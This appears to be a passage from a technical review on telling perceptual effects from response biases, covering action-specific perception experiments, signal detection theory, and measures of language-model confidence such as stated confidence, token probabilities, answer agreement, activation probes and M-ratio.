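They ran an equivalent test with finger movements. Participants put a thumb and index finger into a device behind a monitor, and spreading the fingers moved two bars apart on the screen. The distance between the bars was either two thirds (low gain) or twice (high gain) the distance between the fingers. Participants then adjusted a second pair of bars to show how far apart the first pair was. In other conditions, the fingers controlled the second pair, both pairs, or a separate pair that participants did not have to judge.

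The table shows what two explanations predict for a target of 40 mm. The first assumes that high gain makes the bars that the fingers control look 5% closer together. The second assumes that participants always answer 2 mm too low when the gain is high. Both figures are invented for illustration. The last column gives the actual effect of high gain compared with low gain.

| Bars controlled by the fingers | Setting if appearance changes | Setting if answers are always lower | Result |
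|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 38.0 mm | 38.0 mm | Smaller settings |
| Reference only | 42.1 mm | 38.0 mm | Larger settings |
| Both | 40.0 mm | 38.0 mm | Slightly larger settings |
| Neither | 40.0 mm | 38.0 mm | No significant change |

The reversal is the most informative result, because a fixed habit of answering low cannot produce it. A small but significant effect remained when the fingers controlled both pairs. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that participants moved the target bars first, so the influence of moving them may have weakened by the time participants adjusted the reference bars. They also acknowledge that people may answer differently with the finger device than with mouse buttons. One comparison among the mouse judgments was inconclusive. The effect was significant when the fingers had moved the target and not when they had moved the separate pair, but the difference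 between these two conditions was not significant.

A sincere misjudgment could also produce a reversal. Suppose participants believe that bars under high gain are closer together than they look. They will set the reference too small when the belief concerns the target and too large when it concerns the reference. The cancellation test is therefore good at ruling out a bias in how participants answer, but it can't rule out a mistaken belief about the object.

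Even if high gain did change how the bars looked, greater ability to act may not have been the reason. To set the bars 40 mm apart, participants had to hold their fingers 60 mm apart with low gain but only 20 mm apart with high gain. Feeling their fingers closer together could have made them see the bars as closer together too. Kirsch (2021), in *On the relevance of task instructions for the influence of action*, had 48 people look at a rectangle and spread their fingers until they heard a click. Half were told that they were virtually grasping the rectangle, and half that they were producing a sound. Both groups' judgments of the rectangle's width shifted towards the width of their finger opening, but the grasping group's shifted more.

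Kirsch interprets this as the brain combining sight and touch more fully when they seem to come from the same object. But instructions can also change how people reason about their answers, so the difference between the groups doesn't settle whether the rectangle looked different.

### Correcting people's mistakes

In *What you see and what you are told*, King, Tenhundfeld and Witt (2017) used feedback to test why people playing Pong judge balls to be faster when they have a small paddle. If participants adjust their answers to please the experimenter, telling them when they are wrong gives them a reason to stop. Feedback should also help participants who sincerely infer that a ball was fast, because each correction is evidence against the inference. But if the ball actually looks faster to them, the effect should survive a short session of feedback, since learning to see differently usually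 takes much longer.

Students in the first experiment completed 96 trials without feedback, then 96 with it, then 96 without it. In the middle phase, red text and a buzz followed every wrong answer. The paddle effect appeared in all three phases and did not shrink detectably when the feedback began. All 23 students in the analysis showed the effect while receiving feedback.

In the second experiment, 14 students received feedback on all 288 trials. They switched from mostly answering "slow" to mostly answering "fast" at 45.52 cm per second with the small paddle and 48.99 with the large one, a difference of 3.47. They had not simply tuned out the buzzer, since they said they would give back an average of $2.50 of a hypothetical $5 to be rid of it.

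However, the feedback did less to discourage the paddle effect than it might seem. The correct answer was "slow" for test speeds up to 41.5 cm per second and "fast" for speeds of 50.0 or more. Both switching points lie between those two speeds, so a perfectly consistent player could have shown the full difference between the paddles without ever hearing the buzzer. Real players were less consistent and made mistakes, but they couldn't tell from the buzzer that the paddle was involved.

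The effect in the second experiment was about 1 cm per second, or roughly 25%, smaller than the effect before feedback in the first. The difference was not statistically significant, and King and colleagues calculated that they would have needed more than 1,000 participants to detect one that small. They concluded that at least 75% of the effect is perceptual. This holds only if the feedback removed every contribution from judgment, which the experiment can't guarantee.

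King (2016), in the thesis version of *What you see and what you are told*, also tried false feedback designed to push answers in the opposite direction to the paddle effect. The feedback changed the speeds people reported, but paddle size still affected them, and King found no significant interaction between feedback and paddle size.

If feedback reduced an effect, that would not prove the effect came from judgment either. When people see one flash accompanied by two beeps, they often see two flashes. King and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosenthal and colleagues in which feedback made participants report this illusion less often. Many said they had still seen two flashes, and participants reported the illusion again once the feedback stopped. The feedback had made their answers more accurate about the screen but less accurate about what they saw. King and colleagues included the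 final phase without feedback to detect such suppression.

### Comparing two effects in the same game

Besides the paddle effect, Pong can produce an outcome effect, in which people sometimes judge a ball to be faster when they have just missed it than when they have blocked it. Players don't know the outcome until the ball has almost finished moving, so it can hardly have changed how fast the ball looked on its way across. It probably changes their judgment afterwards. Witt, Tenhundfeld and Bielak (2016) compared the two effects in *Dissociating perception from judgment in the action-specific effect of blocking ease*. They reasoned that if the paddle effect also came from judgment, the two should change together.

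The difficulty is that players miss more often with a small paddle, so the two effects are tangled. Witt and colleagues separated them by fitting an equation to each player's answers:

log-odds of "fast" = constant + b₁ × speed + b₂ × paddle + b₃ × outcome

Here paddle is −1 for small, 0 for medium and 1 for large, and outcome is 0 for a miss and 1 for a block. The coefficient b₂ measures the effect of paddle size among balls with the same speed and outcome.

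They compared adults aged 18 to 37 with adults aged 60 to 84, because earlier research had found older people more prone to some biases in judgment. Blocking the ball roughly halved the odds that an older player would call it fast (average outcome coefficient −0.67), but made almost no difference for a younger player (−0.005). In both groups, the odds of answering "fast" were about 2.4 times as high with the small paddle as with the large one (paddle coefficients −0.44 and −0.45).

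This is good evidence that the paddle effect is more than a reaction to missing. The feedback experiments also support this, because constant feedback removed the outcome effect but not the paddle effect. In another experiment, Witt and colleagues told some of 64 students that the ball would change direction at random, which gave them an excuse for missing. Firestone and Scholl had recommended this kind of cover story. At first the excuse seemed to change neither the outcome effect nor the paddle effect. When the researchers divided the students by skill, it appeared to remove the outcome effect among the better players, but they had not predicted this, and the difference was borderline (p = 0.051).

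Witt and colleagues consider the objection that the outcome effect may also be perceptual, in which case it can't serve as an example of judgment. Later events can sometimes change how an earlier event looks, which psychologists call postdiction, so a miss might make the ball look faster in retrospect. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the outcome effect appears in some experiments but not others.

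A more serious problem is that the paddle effect and the outcome effect could both be effects on judgment, with different causes. Players see the paddle's size from the start of a trial, and those who expect a hard catch may judge the ball to be fast whether or not they then block it. Older and younger players could share that expectation but respond differently to a miss. The comparison shows that the two effects arise from at least partly separate processes, but not that the paddle effect is visual.

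### What several tests can establish together

Witt argues for a perceptual effect by ruling out rival explanations, so the argument depends on having considered all of them. For example, much of the work on Pong may not rule out the player's expectation of a hard catch, because feedback need not correct that expectation and accounting for misses doesn't remove it.

The tests also have to concern the same effect. The triangle results are about tools, the reversal is about finger movements and the feedback results are about Pong, so combining them doesn't strengthen the case for any one of the three. Pong has the broadest record, since the paddle effect has appeared in ratings, in classifications of speed and in direct comparisons with a second moving ball. That last test could include a reversal like the one in Kirsch's experiments. If a small paddle makes the ball a player is trying to block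 look faster, then making the comparison ball the one to block should push the answers the other way.

When tests with different weaknesses give matching results, they can show that the different responses have a common cause. A single test can't show this, because a participant could shade a spoken number, or wait longer before releasing a net, for reasons peculiar to that response. Unrelated biases are much less likely to also change a triangle by the amount that geometry requires and to reverse when the influence moves from the target to the reference. A single change inside the person, before the responses diverge, would predict all of these results, including their directions and approximate sizes. Even if all the tests agreed, the change could be in how the target looked or in what the person believed about it, since a firm belief can guide both words and actions.

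## Why response statistics alone cannot locate a bias

A researcher can look for the source of a bias in the pattern of right and wrong answers, without designing a new test. The usual tool is signal detection theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint light appeared or whether a defendant is guilty. The theory separates how well someone tells two cases apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. This differs from the distinction between seeing and reporting, although many researchers have treated them as the same.

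### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an observer sees one line at a time and calls it "long" or "short". The long lines are 7 cm and the short ones 5 cm. Perception is noisy, so a 7 cm line sometimes looks like 6.5 cm and sometimes like 8 cm. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the perceived lengths of each kind of line follow a bell curve around their average, and both curves have the same standard deviation, here 1.2 cm. The observer answers "long" whenever the perceived length exceeds a cut-off called the criterion, here 6 cm.

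The hit rate is the share of long lines that the observer calls long, and the false-alarm rate is the share of short lines that the observer calls long. In this example they are 79.8% and 20.2%. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the standard formulas for turning these rates into two measures:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

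The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0. A proportion of 0.798 gives 0.83, and 0.202 gives −0.83. The observer therefore has a d' of 1.67 and a c of 0.

The first measure, sensitivity (d'), is the distance between the two averages (2 cm) divided by the standard deviation (1.2 cm). The other measure, c, gives the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the observer says "long" more readily than "short". If an experimenter starts to penalize missed long lines, the observer will probably say "long" more often, which raises both hits and false alarms. In that case c falls while d' stays the same.

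### The same answers from longer-looking lines and a lower criterion

A change in c but not d' does not show that a manipulation affected only the response. For example, when two objects on a screen move towards and then through each other, people more often say that they bounced if a sound plays as they meet. Grove and colleagues found in 2012 that the sound changed c but not d', and concluded that it affected people's decisions and not their perception, but the same result could also occur if the sound changed what people saw.

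In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) argued that a change in c (measured bias) without a change in d' (sensitivity) does not establish a response bias. They used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards. Vision scientists widely accept that this illusion changes how long the line looks. The researchers simulated observers whose perceived lengths changed with the tails while their criterion stayed at 6 cm. The tails changed c but not d', so the usual reasoning would classify this visual illusion as a response bias. The researchers got similar values when they simulated a response bias instead.

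Suppose outward tails add 0.78 cm to the perceived length of every line. Alternatively, suppose the lines look the same as before but the observer lowers the criterion by 0.78 cm. Both changes produce the same responses.

| Case | Average perceived lengths | Criterion | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 5 and 7 cm | 6 cm | 79.8% | 20.2% | 1.67 | 0 |
| Lines look longer | 5.78 and 7.78 cm | 6 cm | 93.1% | 42.7% | 1.67 | −0.65 |
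| Criterion is lower | 5 and 7 cm | 5.22 cm | 93.1% | 42.7% | 1.67 | −0.65 |

The two biases give identical results because each answer depends only on whether the perceived length exceeds the criterion. If the illusion adds b to every length and the criterion is k, then z(hits) is (7 + b − k) / 1.2 and z(false alarms) is (5 + b − k) / 1.2. In both formulas, b and k appear only as the difference b − k. More trials would give a better estimate of that difference but would never show how much of it comes from b.

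The match is exact only if both lines shift by the same amount. The article describes a shift of 13%, which, taken literally, would add 0.91 cm to the long line and 0.65 cm to the short one, raising d' to 1.88. The 0.78 cm used here is 13% of 6 cm. The in-press version of the article also omits the −½ from the formula for c, which would turn −0.65 into 1.30. Colorado State University's *Demos and Code* lists code for an erratum to the article from 2016. The equivalence holds regardless, because it follows from the standard formulas, not the simulation.

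The point of subjective equality, which researchers used to measure the Pong effect, has the same limitation. With the small paddle, the ball may have looked faster, or the players may have needed less apparent speed to answer "fast". *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* makes the same point about such shifts. Signal detection theory gives the position of the criterion relative to the internal responses, but not the absolute position of either.

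A simple rule for answering can imitate a change in appearance. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* describes an experiment in which observers judged whether the middle of three blobs lay above or below the line through the other two. When unsure, they guessed as usual in one condition and always answered "up" in another. The "up" rule shifted the curve relating their answers to the blob's position, without a detectable change in its slope. A real change in where the blob appeared to be could have produced the same shift.

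A change in d' can be misleading too. In the illusion where beeps make one flash look like two, Rosenthal and colleagues found a lower d' with two beeps than with none and took this as evidence of a perceptual effect. Witt and colleagues compared two beeps with one and found similar values of d', about 0.73 and 0.83, but a large difference in the measure of bias. By the usual reasoning, the same illusion would be perceptual in the first comparison and a response bias in the second.

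Witt and colleagues allow an exception for experiments in which some trials contain no signal. If a manipulation makes a faint light look brighter but has no effect on trials without a light, it will raise hits but not false alarms, whereas a lower criterion would raise both. Calling the short lines "absent" would not create a trial without a signal, because the illusion would still affect those lines.

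The claim that c reflects only the decision in this design isn't quite true of the standard formula, which measures c from the halfway point between the two bell curves. That point moves when one of the curves does. If the light's average rises by 0.6 standard deviations and the observer's cut-off stays put, d' rises by 0.6 and c falls by 0.3. The false-alarm rate doesn't change in this case, so it is a safer guide to whether the cut-off has moved.

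In most other designs, researchers need evidence beyond the answers themselves. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* acknowledges that c is formally a measure of response bias, but treats a shift in c as perceptual because brain recordings showed an accompanying asymmetry in activity towards the back of the head. The recordings make a perceptual explanation more plausible, but the asymmetry may not be the cause of the bias.

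### Signs of perception in a task about numbers

Some researchers have proposed using response times and confidence ratings to locate a bias, because they contain information that the choices lack. In *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, Chen and Rahnev tested two such proposals in a task where nothing could change how the stimulus looked.

One proposal uses the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and drifts as evidence comes in until it reaches a boundary and triggers that answer. Someone who favours "long" might start closer to the "long" boundary, or their total might drift towards it more than the evidence warrants. Researchers can estimate the two biases separately by fitting the model to choices and response times. Supporters of the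 proposal interpret a biased starting point as cognitive and a biased drift as perceptual.

The other proposal is to measure where people are least sure. Confidence is usually lowest, and responses slowest, for the most ambiguous stimulus. If a manipulation changes how lines look, a different length should become the most ambiguous, and the point of lowest confidence should move to it. If people only favour one of the answers, that point should stay where it was, according to the proposal.

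In three experiments, Chen and Rahnev showed 85 people whole numbers such as 138. Each number came from one of two bell curves, with averages of 120 and 140 and standard deviations of 20. Participants said which curve had produced the number and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A cue before each number could indicate that one curve was three times as likely as the other, or that correct answers for one curve would earn three or five times as many points. Such a cue can change which curve people choose, but it can't make a printed 138 look like a different number.

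The cues nevertheless produced both supposed signs of a perceptual effect. In an experiment with 32 people that used only cues about likelihood, the estimated drift bias was −0.29 when the cue favoured the lower curve and 0.32 when it favoured the higher one. The starting point also moved. The number at which people were least confident was 135.6 with a cue for the lower curve and 111.5 with a cue for the higher one. Cues about points had weaker effects on choices and confidence. The evidence from response times was also weaker, as the slowest point shifted significantly only in the experiment on likelihood.

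Sound reasoning would produce the shift in confidence. If both curves are equally likely, 130 is the most ambiguous number. If the higher curve is three times as likely, the most ambiguous number falls to 130 − 20 × ln 3, or about 108, because it takes a number that low to offset the cue. If the lower curve is three times as likely, the most ambiguous number rises to about 152. People who use the cue sensibly should therefore be least confident near 108 or 152 instead of 130, even though they see every number correctly.

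Chen and Rahnev still think the confidence test is useful. They reason that a perceptual effect should always shift the point of lowest confidence, so if that point doesn't move, the effect is probably not perceptual. This inference requires enough data to distinguish no shift from a small one.

They also suggest testing any proposed sign of a perceptual effect on a task where perception can't change. Researchers who study language models can run a stricter version of this check by using a script to add ten points to every confidence number a model has already given. This edit can't affect the model's computation, so if a proposed sign of changed internal confidence appears in the edited numbers, it isn't specific to internal changes.

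### A uniform rise in stated confidence

Suppose a language model answers ten questions. It states 80% confidence for five answers, four of which are right, and 40% for the other five, two of which are right. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.71. A developer then changes the prompt, and the model gives the same answers but states 90% and 50%. Either its internal confidence has risen or its report policy now adds ten points.

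| Case | Internal confidence | Report policy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80% and 40% | Reports it unchanged | 80% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Internal rise | 90% and 50% | Reports it unchanged | 90% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Reporting rise | 80% and 40% | Adds ten points | 90% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The last two rows match because, as in the line example, the stated number is the sum of an internal value and an adjustment. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, so it stays the same under any change that preserves the order and creates no ties.

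A drop in AUROC wouldn't locate the change either. If the report policy turned every internal value above 30% into 100%, all ten answers would tie and AUROC would fall to 0.50, even though the internal values still separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before. AUROC would also fall to 0.50 if the internal values stopped separating them.

The same problem arises with a model's answers. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 sentences to classify as positive or negative, as speech or writing, and as complete or missing a "the". In some prompts, they warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. In all three tasks, GPT-5's criterion c was below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was, so the model gave the risky answer less often. The other two models usually shifted in the same direction.

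Servajean and Servajean conclude that the models adjusted their criterion in response to a warning about risk. The measured criterion, c, would have moved in the same way if the warning had instead shifted the internal evidence about every sentence by a constant amount. Their reading is the natural one, because the warning contains no information about whether a sentence is positive. In a few comparisons, sensitivity (d') also changed, by up to 41% for GPT-5 on the task with the missing "the". A change in criterion alone cannot explain the change in d' if the assumptions behind d' hold.

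### Meta-d' and metacognitive efficiency

In psychology, metacognitive sensitivity is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. AUROC measures this, but it also depends on how hard the task is. In an example from Maniscalco and Lau, the evidence for two kinds of stimulus averages −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 1, so d' is 2. The observer chooses the first kind when the evidence is below zero and the second when it is above, and reports high confidence when the evidence is more than 1 away from zero. The observer therefore reports high confidence in 59% of the right answers and 14% of the wrong ones.

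If the observer follows the same rule on a harder task with a d' of 1, the percentages become 45% and 22%. Confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones less well, although the observer uses the evidence in the same way.

Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. Suppose someone has a d' of 2 on the choices but reports high confidence for 45% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d' of 1 would give those ratings, so this person's meta-d' is 1.

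Metacognitive efficiency, or M-ratio, is meta-d' divided by d', which here gives 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information behind the choice, and a lower value means they use only some of it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that a value above 1 means confidence draws on information beyond what drove the choice. For example, a person might notice a mistake just after answering.

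In principle, a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings should not affect M-ratio. That makes it useful for comparing models with different reporting habits, but it also means we can't use it to identify the source of such a habit.

Researchers who study people also disagree about how well M-ratio works. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that M-ratio still depends somewhat on how well people do the task, and that a person's score varies considerably between tests with the usual number of trials. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, accepted such criticisms but found no alternative that clearly outperformed M-ratio.

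### Efficiency scores for language models

Servajean and Servajean applied the measure to the same three models and tasks, this time asking each model for an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. They used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences for each estimate, far more than a human participant could classify. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90.

The correction for difficulty matters because AUROC closely followed d' across models and tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.9. AUROC differed between tasks for both GPT-5 and DeepSeek, but neither model's M-ratio changed significantly. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging whether sentences were positive than Mistral had when telling speech from writing, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. AUROC is still more useful for deciding which answers to check, because it measures how well the ratings pick out errors on a given task.

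*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compared six models on exam questions, mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 confidence scale, their M-ratios ranged from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. A 0–20 scale raised the ratio for every model, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, while accuracy stayed about the same. The simplest explanation is that the models report confidence better on the shorter scale. If so, part of what looked like poor self-knowledge was an effect of the scale.

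These ratios need a different interpretation from Servajean and Servajean's, however, because Dai and Wang computed both d' and meta-d' from how confidence related to correctness, rather than computing d' from choices between two kinds of stimulus. Their meta-d' still measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and for GPT-5.2 it rose from 1.84 to 1.92 on the shorter scale. But dividing meta-d' by a d' from the same data doesn't show how much of the information behind the choices reached the ratings.

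Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, dropped M-ratio from an earlier version of the study because the questions were open-ended, with no choice between two alternatives from which to compute d'. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives takes the numerator and denominator from the same table, which forces the ratio close to 1. The remaining differences mostly reflect whether confidence varies more among right answers or wrong ones. Cacioli's original M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a direct measure of that difference in spread.

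The objection also affects *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), which cites M-ratios from open-ended trivia as evidence that the efficiency of a model's confidence varies between subjects. That conclusion may still be right, because Cacioli found differences between subjects with a measure that doesn't need a two-way choice. It is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

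I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the confidence is known, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I/H is 0 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when it always reveals whether the answer is right. In the ten-answer example, the ratio is 0.13 in all three rows of the table, so this measure can't distinguish an internal rise from a reporting rise either.

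Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, measuring confidence by their token probabilities rather than by the confidence they stated. On trivia questions, the score ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 0.30 for Llama-3-8B-Base. Keeping only the most confident half of the answers raised Llama's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%. Llama's confidence was therefore more useful for finding errors, although Gemma remained more accurate.

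Scoring errors can be mistaken for properties of a model's confidence. Earlier versions of the study also reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that finding after discovering that the automatic scorer often marked long correct answers as wrong. For one model, it rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted. With better scoring, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness went from −1.00 to −0.80 on the trivia questions, which is weak evidence with only four models, and to zero on a second set of questions.

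Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether their models monitor themselves or only imitate how people express confidence. An M-ratio of 0.65 could come from a model that has a good internal signal but reports it badly, or from one that accurately reports a poor signal. To tell these apart, a researcher has to measure the signal independently of the model's stated confidence.

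## Choosing an internal measure to compare with the report

To measure a model's confidence without relying on the number it states, researchers mainly use the probabilities of the words in its answer, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, or a probe on its activations. The choice matters because these measures often disagree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement across repeated attempts and with probes in five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the probe, while the probe and agreement matched moderately well on most question sets.

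### Token probabilities

Token-probability confidence requires access to the model's output probabilities. If an answer has several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

The probability a model gives to the words of an answer measures how strongly it favours those words at that point in the text, which isn't quite the same as favouring the answer. A model that gives "Mumbai" a probability of 0.5 and "Bombay" 0.4 strongly favours one city, but the probability of either name alone makes it look unsure.

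A bigger problem arises with models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model states it, so the model gives the last few tokens a very high probability even if the reasoning is wrong. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured this with five models and three sets of mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B-Thinking got 81.0% of the hardest set right, and the calibration error of its answer tokens was 0.190. That equals its error rate, as it would if nearly every answer had a probability close to 1. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, the probability of the next answer rose to almost 1 after one round of reasoning and answering.

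Averaging over the whole text, including the reasoning, helps somewhat. Ma and colleagues found that this average tended to rise as Llama-3.1-8B wrote correct solutions and fall as it wrote wrong ones. The average had a lower calibration error than the answer tokens for every model and problem set, but on the hardest set the error still ranged from 0.144 to 0.636. The average also depends on how predictable the wording of the reasoning is.

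Another method, P(True), gives the model its own answer and prompts it to say whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This avoids scoring tokens that the reasoning has already determined, but the model is still answering a question about confidence, so a report policy could affect the score just as it affects a stated number.

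### The same answer scored after different prompts

Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this matters across 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. They asked each model for a short guess and the probability that the guess was right. They held the guess, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong fixed, and changed only how they calculated the token probability.

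The guess had an average token probability of 0.149 when it followed a bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had originally produced it. Token probability also ranked the answers differently in the two cases, with its AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons, so on average it looked better than token probability measured after the bare question and worse than token probability measured in the original prompt. This reversal was statistically clear in 8 of the 20 combinations. When the measures were compared by calibration error, the one that looked better also changed in 8 combinations.

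Most of the change came from the instruction. Adding a request for only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, removed the average advantage of stated confidence. One likely reason is that a chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, so a low probability for a name on its own may reflect the unexpected format more than doubt about the answer.

The effect on AUROC was much smaller for multiple-choice questions, where it averaged 0.043 and never changed which measure looked better. The method of marking answers can also matter. Requiring an exact match changed the difference in calibration error by 0.181 after a bare question, but by only 0.005 in the original prompt.

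When a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it, Kim and Kang recommend using the prompt that produced the answer. Their models didn't reason before answering, so using the original prompt doesn't solve the problem of near-certain final tokens. The stated number, token probability and mark should also refer to the same string of text. When the researchers supplied correct answers, stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form of a name than for a listed alternative.

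### Agreement among repeated answers

To measure agreement, a researcher asks the same question perhaps ten times in separate conversations, with random sampling turned on, and groups the answers by meaning. The simplest score is the share of these answers that match the original answer. Another is semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread across more groups. Both can be computed from the model's text alone, so they work on almost any model, but asking ten times takes about ten times as much compute as asking once.

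Ghosh and colleagues found agreement the most informative of their measures. On 842 questions, they calculated resolution, which is how much accuracy varies between groups of answers with different confidence:

resolution = Σ (share of answers in group) × (accuracy in group − overall accuracy)²

Agreement scored 0.064, the probe 0.052 and stated confidence 0.032, out of a possible 0.202. The ranking was reversed for calibration error, which was lowest for stated confidence because its calibrated values stayed close to the average accuracy.

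Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found a larger difference in DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions. Without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 and semantic entropy 0.88. The comparison isn't exact, because entropy predicted whether the most common of ten answers was right, while stated confidence was about a single answer. About 200 tokens of forced reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.72, and longer reasoning brought it close to entropy's.

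Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to draw on and has to explore alternatives in text first. Their own entropy results complicate this, because the model gave the ten answers without reasoning. Its output probabilities already contained useful information about its uncertainty, though its stated confidence barely reflected it.

Agreement between a model's answers is misleading when the model repeats the same mistake. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, gave three models passages containing plausible errors. The models then gave mostly wrong answers to some questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, and token-level uncertainty stayed low. If every attempt repeats the error in the passage, agreement will be high even though the answers are wrong. Agreement can also miss a slip in a single attempt, because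 it measures how the model usually answers the question.

### Probes on activations

Training a probe requires access to the model's activations and a set of questions with known outcomes. The outcome might be whether the answer was right, how often repeated attempts were right, or how much they differed. The researcher records the activations h at a fixed token, such as the last one in the question, and finds weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b predicts the outcome. The researcher must then test the probe's predictions on new questions.

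A probe can succeed by picking up features of the question. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that used only the words in the prompt. At the earliest layer where the probe became informative, it did no better than this classifier in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states added only about 0.05 to AUROC once the comparison included features of the question.

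Some probes' results cannot be explained by surface features of the text. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier based on the wording and length of the questions and answers had an AUROC of only about 0.56 to 0.59, too low to account for the probes' results.

Even a probe that predicts accuracy better than the wording does may not be measuring anything specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's accuracy from another model's activations. These usually did about as well as probes on the model's own activations, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions. When the researchers tested only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on the model's own activations did about 5% better on factual questions and no better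 in mathematics.

### One question with four different numbers

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, answers 53 and states 90% confidence. The right answer is 47. The model was wrong because it counted the six multiples of 15 twice. In ten new attempts, it answers 53 five times, 47 four times and 46 once. This example is invented.

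| Measure | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | The number in the reply |
| Token probability | 0.99 | How likely the model was to write 53 after this reasoning |
| Agreement | 0.50 | How often a new attempt gives 53 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.40 | How often the model is right on questions with similar activations |

The stated 90% looks 9 points too low, 40 points too high or 50 points too high, depending on the measure. All three measures could be working properly, because they describe different things. The semantic entropy of the ten new answers is 0.94, but this isn't a probability, so it can't be subtracted from 90%.

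The probe's 0.40 matches the share of new attempts that were right, but it doesn't show that the model had evidence against 53. The probe uses activations from before the model started solving the problem, so it would have given the same score to an attempt that correctly reached 47.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models contain good information about their own accuracy but fail to state it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B three types of prompt: one to solve a problem, one to rate confidence without solving it, and a joint prompt to do both. They used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

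To measure accuracy, they had the model attempt each question 50 times and calculated the share of right answers. They then trained one probe to predict accuracy from activations under the prompt that didn't mention confidence, and another to predict stated confidence from activations under the rating prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's score at layer 21 had a correlation of 0.80 with binned accuracy. On test questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

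Miao and Ungar compared the weights of the two probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so they concluded that the model probably represents accuracy and stated confidence separately.

Miao and Ungar also computed directions by subtracting one average activation from another, for example the average for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions was as high as 0.26 under the rating prompt and as low as −0.63 under the joint prompt. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging confidence.

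However, the joint prompt in their appendix has the model rate its confidence before solving the problem. Since the activations come from the end of the prompt, no written reasoning could have affected them. The reversal may instead come from the change in instructions, and it could also partly reflect the model's poor calibration. If the questions that get high confidence are mostly the ones the model gets wrong, the two subtractions use nearly the same groups in opposite order, which by itself pushes the cosine towards −1.

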